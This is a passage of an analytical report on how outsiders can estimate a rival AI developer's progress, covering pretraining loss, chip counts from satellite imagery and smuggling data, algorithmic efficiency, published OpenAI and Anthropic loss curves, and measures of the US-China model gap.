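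The researchers chose Pythia because it was the only public model family they knew of with enough detail. Other developers release a model's weights but too few versions from earlier in training, or do not disclose how much text each model was trained on. OpenAI forecast HumanEval performance across a factor of 1,000 in compute, ten times further than these researchers could reliably forecast. This may be partly because OpenAI controlled the methods and excluded the hardest problems.

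### When the same loss brings different abilities

Pretrained models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design, as long as they learned from the same data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found this in 2025, and Lourie and colleagues rely on it in their tuning experiments. A developer can hold its data fixed while it compares two designs, but rivals train on different data, so the regularity is of little use to outsiders comparing one company's models with another's.

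Loss prediction also stops at the end of pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Epoch AI's index puts their capability scores at about 129 and 147. That gap is slightly smaller than the one between Lorica's figures, and the margins of error are far from overlapping. Among models that developers had not trained to reason at length, the highest score on the index rose by about 6 points a year. At that rate, an 18-point gain would take three years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

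Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training makes that knowledge accessible, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Two models with the same loss may have about the same amount of knowledge but differ greatly in what they can do with it.

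This later stage may also have scaling laws. When it released o3, OpenAI reported that more compute improved performance in large-scale reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining. OpenAI had used ten times more compute than before, both for this training and for the model's reasoning when it answers, and still saw gains. A developer that has measured this trend can forecast from both it and the pretraining curve, which a rival who knew only the pretraining loss could not do. An agreement that limited only pretraining loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

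### Where Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from general release, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a program to give defenders the model first, described these abilities as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". (An agentic model works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.) Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, said that the company had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

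Developers can foresee an ability they did not train for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review, its first of this kind, before giving staff wide access to an early version on February 24. Anthropic presents the "striking leap" in cyber capabilities as a finding from its testing. It seems to have known that a strong model was coming but learned only from tests how good the model was at cyber tasks.

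Even after Mythos Preview was finished, Anthropic found it hard to say how large the overall gain was. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, so the model's combined score had a wide margin of error. Estimates of how much Anthropic's rate of progress had increased ranged from a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on when analysts assumed the speedup began. Late in the process, the company also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

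Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to measure the jump from outside. Most of them test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. In exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

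Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws in the first place. Companies with access reported many more serious vulnerabilities than before, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

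The largest gain was thus in the part of an attack where every step has to work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that in internal testing, Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. In one simulated network run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had ever done. The institute called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. These results are consistent with the 20-step calculation, in which fairly steady progress on each step produces a sudden change in the chance of completing all 20, but they don't prove that this is what happened.

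Some outsiders missed the jump at first even though they had test results. Evaluators had run some of their benchmarks on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities, and several of the tests were nearly too easy to separate the two models. Critics who had seen these results reasonably said that the model was nothing special, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

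A foreign intelligence service would have had a harder time. One looking for a cyberweapons program at Anthropic before April would have found a company training a better programming model, as all its competitors were.

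## Counting a rival's computing power

Nobody outside Anthropic could watch Mythos Preview's abilities form during training, but someone had to buy, house and cool the chips that trained it. An analyst can count a rival's chips by tracking them from factory to buyer, or by looking for the buildings that house them. Both methods work fairly well for chips that a rival isn't trying to hide.

### Following the chips

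Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. The research group Epoch AI uses chip prices and Nvidia's revenue from computing products, about $102 billion in the year to January 2025, to work out how many chips the company sold. To divide those chips among owners, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data center revenue.

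Customs records and estimates of domestic production help outsiders estimate each country's share of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI compute added since 2022 at about 10%, including chips China makes itself, and the American share at 72%. For May 2025, Epoch AI had estimated 15% for China by adding up known clusters of chips, so the result depends a good deal on the method.

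### From a satellite photograph to a training run

AI chips produce so much heat that most large data centers need cooling equipment outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI looks for this equipment, along with backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. They check the result against building permits and company statements. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building.

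Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a useful example. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that its computers can draw 170 megawatts. Analysts concluded that one building was running partly because its fans were blurred in the image and there were cars parked in front. To get from power to chips, they divide:

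chips = computer power / (power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the server, the networking and other equipment, and Epoch AI uses 1.74 for chips that Nvidia didn't make. If each Huawei chip draws 800 watts and can do 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers (round figures for illustration), the site has 170,000,000 / (800 × 1.74), or about 122,000 chips. Together they can do about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents.

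Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so at full speed the site could do 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a three-month training run. No real run gets that much. Some chips do other work, some break, and the rest spend much of their time waiting for data. The total depends on what the analyst assumes about each:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's chips used for the run | 50% | 80% | 100% |
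| Share of the time they are running | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Share of top speed while running | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| FLOP in three months | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |

The high figure is more than six times the low one. If training requires 16-bit numbers, which roughly halve the chips' top speed, the low figure also halves and the gap becomes more than twelvefold. The photograph is therefore a smaller source of error than the guesses about how Huawei's customers use the chips. Some comparisons are still possible despite this uncertainty. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which could do the same three-month run in about six days if it used its chips equally well.

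### Smuggled chips

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so anyone who smuggles them in has a reason to keep them out of the records. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). On December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it.

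The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but the amount of compute smuggled is still an estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts it at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of all the compute in China, and the top figure would be more than half.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first was to add up the chips that indictments and journalists had described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and then adjust for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch thinks investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. If all the allegations were true, the total would be about 375,000 at 80% detection and 3 million at 10%. This method gave a median of 530,000. The second method, which multiplied the number of dealers in China by the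 number of chips each one sells, gave a median of 700,000.

Other estimates are similar, but their agreement is less reassuring because they are not independent. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but said the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer calculation from CNAS, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as the starting point for another estimate. If CNAS misjudged the dealers, the other two estimates may contain the same error.

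Customs data are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Even the manufacturer can lose track of its chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some inspections, that Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by the company, and that the Justice Department is investigating. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Megaspeed kept importing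 Nvidia chips after that. A foreign analyst without Nvidia's sales records would be even less likely to find the missing 50,000.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without bringing them into China. Fortune (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, planning to build models in data centers there and take them home. More often, a customer can rent chips abroad and use them over the internet. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that American rules generally allowed such rentals, so its smuggling estimate leaves them out.

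Rented compute is harder to estimate than smuggled compute because renting involves few crimes to investigate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that major American cloud providers own and allows for what American AI companies rent. It concludes that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million. Its author knows of no provider that discloses the figure to the public or the US government.

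Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. That would put the rented amount near the bottom of the range. If it were near the top, rented chips alone would be about four-fifths of the total.

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 should reveal more. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, says the rule will stop companies from using data centers in other countries to get around chip export limits. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Data centers that already exceed that amount have 90 days to get a license.

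The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of Horinger. The rule counts the chips in linked data centers together, so a provider cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them.

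License applications should give American officials their first systematic view of this compute, though China's other rivals may not see the applications. When BIS announced the rule, it did not say how much computing was involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

The effect on Chinese developers may eventually provide another clue, since a large slowdown would suggest that they had been renting many chips. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. But that forecast also reflects a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and the state of China's own chips, so it can't be used to calculate how many chips the developers rented.

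### What the chips can do, and what they are doing

An accurate count of Chinese-made chips would still leave their quality uncertain. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new compute, but it compared the chips by rated speed, which may differ from their speed in practice. Performance also depends on how fast a chip moves data, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's B200 can move data to and from memory almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of that claim as an open question.

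A rival could also spread its chips over many sites. Ten 17-megawatt data centers would match Horinger, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%, so the true total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times what it has found. Most of the sites it covers are in the US, and coverage of a secretive rival could easily be worse. Training one model across distant sites is slower and harder, but small sites can run experiments and serve customers while the largest site is used for training.

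Ownership also doesn't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers rent the chips they use, and the contracts for a particular building are often secret. A developer divides its chips between training its next model, running experiments and serving customers. All three produce heat, so heat alone doesn't show how the chips are being used. Even METR's staff at Anthropic did not get to check how the company divided its compute.

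How a rival divides its chips between uses matters most if it decides to hurry. Suppose a developer uses a fifth of its chips to train its next model. By shutting down its experiments and commercial service, it could put five times as much compute into training without buying more chips. Customers would notice if the service shut down, but a developer that mostly uses its models internally could make the switch without outsiders noticing.

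### How tightly compute limits a rival

The best argument for counting chips is that a rival cannot quickly build many more of them. At Horinger, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building started running in June 2025, so anyone watching the site had about 20 months' warning. Chip factories also limit the total. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (a component its AI chips need) as China will supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

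The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A rival whose stock grew at that rate would have about 1.6 times as much compute after six months. If it needed ten times its current compute to reach the threshold with its current methods, it would have to wait two and a half years.

Government decisions can change a rival's computing power faster than construction can. If the US allowed China to buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, a case that CFR considers, China would gain more compute than it could make itself before 2028 or 2029. The H200 has about the same rated speed as the H100, so the sale could more than double China's stock.

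Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had legally bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the range for smuggled chips brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. The high end is slightly less than twice the low end, a gap equal to about eight months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Adding the estimate for rented chips widens the range to roughly 2.2 to 12 million, a more than fivefold gap equal to nearly two years of growth. The size of any one training run is even harder to bound, because a rival can move chips to it from other work. Better algorithmic efficiency would also let the same chips produce a more capable model.

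## Software progress that chip counts miss

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed this in December, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. Huawei's data center at Horinger could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, under mid-range assumptions about how its customers use the chips. A Chinese developer may therefore already have enough chips to train a frontier Claude model and lack only the methods and data.

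Finding those methods takes much more compute than the final training run. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text that models write for other models to learn from). But Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. An analyst who knows how many chips a rival has therefore also needs to know how much capability the rival gets from each one.

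### Measuring a better method

Some improvements change the network. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, has many parts but uses only a few of them for each token, so the developer gets much of the benefit of a large network with the compute needed to run a smaller one. Other improvements change the data, as when a developer filters out spam and repeated text so that it uses its compute on more useful text.

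To put a number on such gains, researchers pick a level of performance and compare how much compute the old and new methods need to reach it:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

If last year's methods took 100 units of compute to reach a loss of 0.85 and this year's take 25, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled. Researchers can instead measure the compute needed to reach a given test score. That works better when the models learned from different data, because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its own training data.

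*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known historical estimate of software progress. Using more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold across that interval.

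A developer can measure this progress more directly by comparing its new models with its own old methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how companies do this. Suppose a company trained its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It extends its 2025 scaling law and finds that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3. Davidson thinks rumors of tenfold gains each year come from calculations like this. An outsider can test the new model once it is public, but usually knows neither the old scaling law nor the compute used to train the new model.

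### Gains that small experiments miss

Outsiders can try to reproduce software progress by training small models with old and new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Ho and colleagues' work implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments on the main innovations of those years accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

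The researchers found most of the missing gain by comparing methods at several scales. The advantage of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, over its predecessor, the LSTM, grew as compute increased. By extrapolating that advantage to large training runs, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

An advantage grows in this way when the new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose two methods have the same loss at the smallest scale and the same floor. The loss above that floor falls as C^(−0.10) with the old method and as C^(−0.11) with the new one, where C is compute in multiples of the smallest run. The old method needs C^1.1 to match the new method at compute C, so the efficiency gain is a factor of C^0.1. The new method has no advantage on the smallest run, but the gain is a factor of 3.2 with 100,000 times the compute and a factor of 10 with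 ten billion times.

Davidson gives a similar example, also with made-up numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be only 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do the smaller run in about three days, but would need almost 800 years for the larger one. An outside team with a small budget would measure a 10% improvement and might conclude that a rival's new design hardly mattered, while the rival was getting four times as much from its chips at the larger scale.

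Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured software progress from the outside at small scale. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests instead of on loss. Better data made training 12.0 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

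Patel and Han warn that large models may behave differently from small ones. A small model can absorb only a little, so the choice of training data matters a lot, whereas a large one may learn more from a greater quantity of mediocre text. The main benefit of better model designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect. If they are right, their experiment overstates the role of data at the frontier and understates the role of model design. They also did not test synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely.

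The estimates vary a great deal when converted to annual rates:

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, without scale effects | Innovations of 2012–2023 | At most 1.5-fold |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data of 2019–2025, at small scale | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Published results of 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Rumors that Davidson mentions | Leading companies' private work | 10-fold |

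Over two years, software progress would let each chip do the work of about 2.3 chips at the lowest estimated rate and 100 at the highest. This range is far wider than the roughly fivefold uncertainty about China's computing power, even with rented chips included. Part of the range reflects real differences, because the estimates cover different years and scales. But an analyst studying a secretive rival still has to decide which rate applies, and small experiments will tend to suggest one that is too low.

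### OpenAI's loss curve

The loss figures that Pachocki published on November 22, 2026, gave outsiders a rare look at a leading developer's own record of progress. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest public model, had a loss of 0.761, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732.

Most of the improvement since GPT-4 came in a few months. GPT-4o, released more than a year after GPT-4, still had a loss of 0.904, against GPT-4's 0.913. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the new run of improvement to GPT-5.3, in early 2026. METR's Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration since February 2026, but that figure depends on how the trend is fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives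 METR's range as roughly fourfold to tenfold.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The company admits it had little unseen text. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens, starting with GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. If, for illustration, GPT-4o needed 5% fewer tokens than GPT-4 for the same code, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be equivalent to about 0.859 on GPT-4's tokens, and the improvement over GPT-4 would be six times as large as it looks. This kind of correction would make the early part of the curve steeper but would not remove the steep fall in 2026.

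Ord has also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models are trained on more of. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the choice of data hardly changed the relationship between loss and ability. OpenAI's models could behave differently, but a large change in the pace of pretraining still seems the most likely explanation.

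Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.70 to 0.68, but doesn't know which abilities. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months at the rate since February 2026, or in 17 to 28 months at the earlier rate. Even an outsider who has the whole loss curve has to decide which rate to assume will continue.

### AI researchers or stored-up ideas

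The more alarming explanation for the change is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated that AI accounted for most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. If this is also happening at OpenAI, each better model should help produce the next, and loss could keep falling this fast or faster.

On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem. In gw's account, the company could then apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, on chips it had acquired during that time but could not use well for pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. March is also close to the bend in METR's graph. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, long enough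 for a very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate at three or four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the "null hypothesis to beat", and criticizes METR for leaving it out. If it is right, OpenAI may be near the end of a one-time gain. Once the company has used its stored-up ideas and spare chips, loss should fall more slowly again, unless AI assistance takes over.

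OpenAI's own account is closer to gw's. According to 自由時報, Pachocki attributed the 2026 gains mostly to long-term research and more compute, and only a smaller part to automation. I would give this statement some weight, even though a company could have reasons to play down how much its AI is doing. Pachocki was arguing for limits on AI development and warning that AI might greatly speed up research as soon as 2027, and a larger role for automation would have strengthened that case.

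### Anthropic's curve

On December 4, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses back to its first Claude model. They come from different text, so outsiders cannot compare the values with OpenAI's, but they can compare how the pace changed. 凤凰网 lists these figures:

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
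| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Best unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The pace at which Anthropic's loss fell roughly doubled, from about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview to about 0.043 a year from then until November. That doubling depends on models Anthropic has not released. Its best public model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, and the public models alone show little or no speed-up after April. METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of its calculation and still found a sevenfold change. According to Techkoll, METR judges that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

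This is some evidence for gw's explanation. If AI assistance were the main reason for OpenAI's sevenfold change, Anthropic should show a similar one, since its researchers also rely heavily on AI. A problem that OpenAI had and then fixed would explain why the bend is so much sharper there. But the comparison covers few models and uses two different bodies of text, so it isn't conclusive.

The evidence for AI assistance at Anthropic is itself open to other readings. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

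software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

As an illustration, if Anthropic had 2.5 times as much research compute as its earlier trend would have provided, that alone would speed up progress about 1.5-fold. Extra productivity would then need to contribute only a further factor of 1.3 to double the pace. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

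Another LessWrong commentator, nostalgebraist, notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the growth rate of capability scores roughly doubled once at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but at different times. OpenAI's increase came in 2024 with its first reasoning models, when AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. Anthropic's came in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may have adopted later, could explain both increases. It can't explain a faster fall in pretraining loss, because it happens after pretraining.

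### Data that would decide

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same scaling law as the earlier ones, the improvement came mostly from more compute. If their losses are lower than that law predicts, OpenAI's methods or data improved. OpenAI could further separate the effects of compute and methods with Davidson's proposed test of training a model with the 2026 methods but only 2025's compute. In Davidson's example, the measured gain drops from about 3 to 2.5, because some of the new methods' advantage appears only in the larger run.

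Better methods could still have come from people or from AI. A record of when someone first proposed and tested each improvement would help show which. If most of the gains came from ideas that predate capable coding agents, gw is probably right. If agents proposed many of them, or ran experiments the staff would never have had time for, AI deserves more of the credit. Tadepalli's explanation would remain possible unless the company also disclosed how much compute its researchers used over the same period.

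Without such records, outsiders can wait for more models. A slowdown in 2027 would favor the gw explanation, while a continued or faster decline would favor AI assistance. But at the 2026 pace, OpenAI could enter Pachocki's 0.70 to 0.68 range before that evidence arrived.

### Traces of software progress

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's acceleration only because the company chose to publish it, about nine months after it began. Public capability indexes from Epoch AI and METR show no change of pace at that time, according to Techkoll. In a December note, METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, and that progress on this can raise scores while loss barely changes. This happened at OpenAI in 2024. A rival watching only scores or only loss would have missed one of the two accelerations.

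Some clues were public. gw's account relies on a remark by Brockman and on industry reporting about OpenAI's trouble with pretraining, and the press reported in December 2025 that the company was working on a fix. These clues help explain the curve now that it is public, but nobody could have calculated a sevenfold change from them. Company filings can be more specific, as Anthropic's statements to investors about its research threshold were, but a private company or a state project would not have to file anything.

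Research papers are a weaker guide to software progress than they once were. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that their governments were working on a bomb. The leading American AI companies already keep most of their best methods secret, so outsiders could infer little from further silence. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun produce a dated record of improvements, but only for a very small model, so they miss gains that depend on scale.

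Hiring can reveal what a rival is working on, such as when it recruits many specialists in training data. It reveals less about results, and it will become a poorer guide as AI agents do more of the work. Prices and speed are more direct evidence of progress. A developer that offers the same ability at a much lower price, or with much faster answers, may have found a more efficient design. But it may instead have bought better chips or accepted a lower profit, and a model that is cheap to run was not necessarily cheap to train.

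Published model weights are the most informative trace, because anyone who has them can measure the model's loss directly. Ivanov measured it for models released between January 2025 and July 2026, correcting for their different tokenizers. At a fixed loss, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, an analyst who knew a rival's exact loss would still miss much of its progress. A small team can make these measurements, although DeepSeek V4 Pro was too large for Ivanov's machine. American analysts can use this method on Chinese developers that release their weights, but Chinese analysts can't use it on the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which remain closed.

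## Judging a rival by its released models and cost claims

People who compare American and Chinese AI usually look at how released models score on tests, and seldom at pretraining loss. Published estimates of the gap in 2026 ranged from 3% to eight months, and both figures can describe the same pair of models.

### Percentages, points and months

The simplest way to state a gap is as a percentage on one benchmark. In September 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a broad set of questions, puzzles and tasks, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8% of the higher score. This is the source of Bloomberg Intelligence's widely reported 3% gap, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026).

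If two models both answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores will be close, even if one is much better at harder work the test leaves out.

A combined index gets around this by estimating how hard each task is as well as how capable each model is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates AI models, has one. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) assumed that

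chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI found the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then stretched the scale so that 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a given task. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores mean anything.

Governments usually want the gap measured in months. The usual method is to ask how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match the leader's current best. It matters more to a state that fears being overtaken, but it is a forecast. In July, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot,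 was about five months behind the American frontier on the backward-looking measure, but didn't expect Chinese models to match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro the next day. CAISI and Epoch AI tested both:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
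| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| CAISI's index | 1260 | 800 | 460 points |
| Epoch AI's index | 158.7 | 149.2 | 9.4 points |

The models look nearly equal on the science scores alone, but GPT-5.5's 460-point lead on CAISI's index means its odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times better than V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 60% of the time.

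CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the 9.4-point gap on that index also represents about eight months of progress.

### Estimates of the gap between China and the United States

Bloomberg Intelligence has several times published the percentage gap between the best US model and the best Chinese one. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The 3% figure came after V4.1 Flash. Because the measure compares only the top models, it gives little indication of how many strong models each country has. Only 3 of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

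Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 9% came two months later. Someone who put the two in one chart would conclude that China's deficit had more than tripled that spring.

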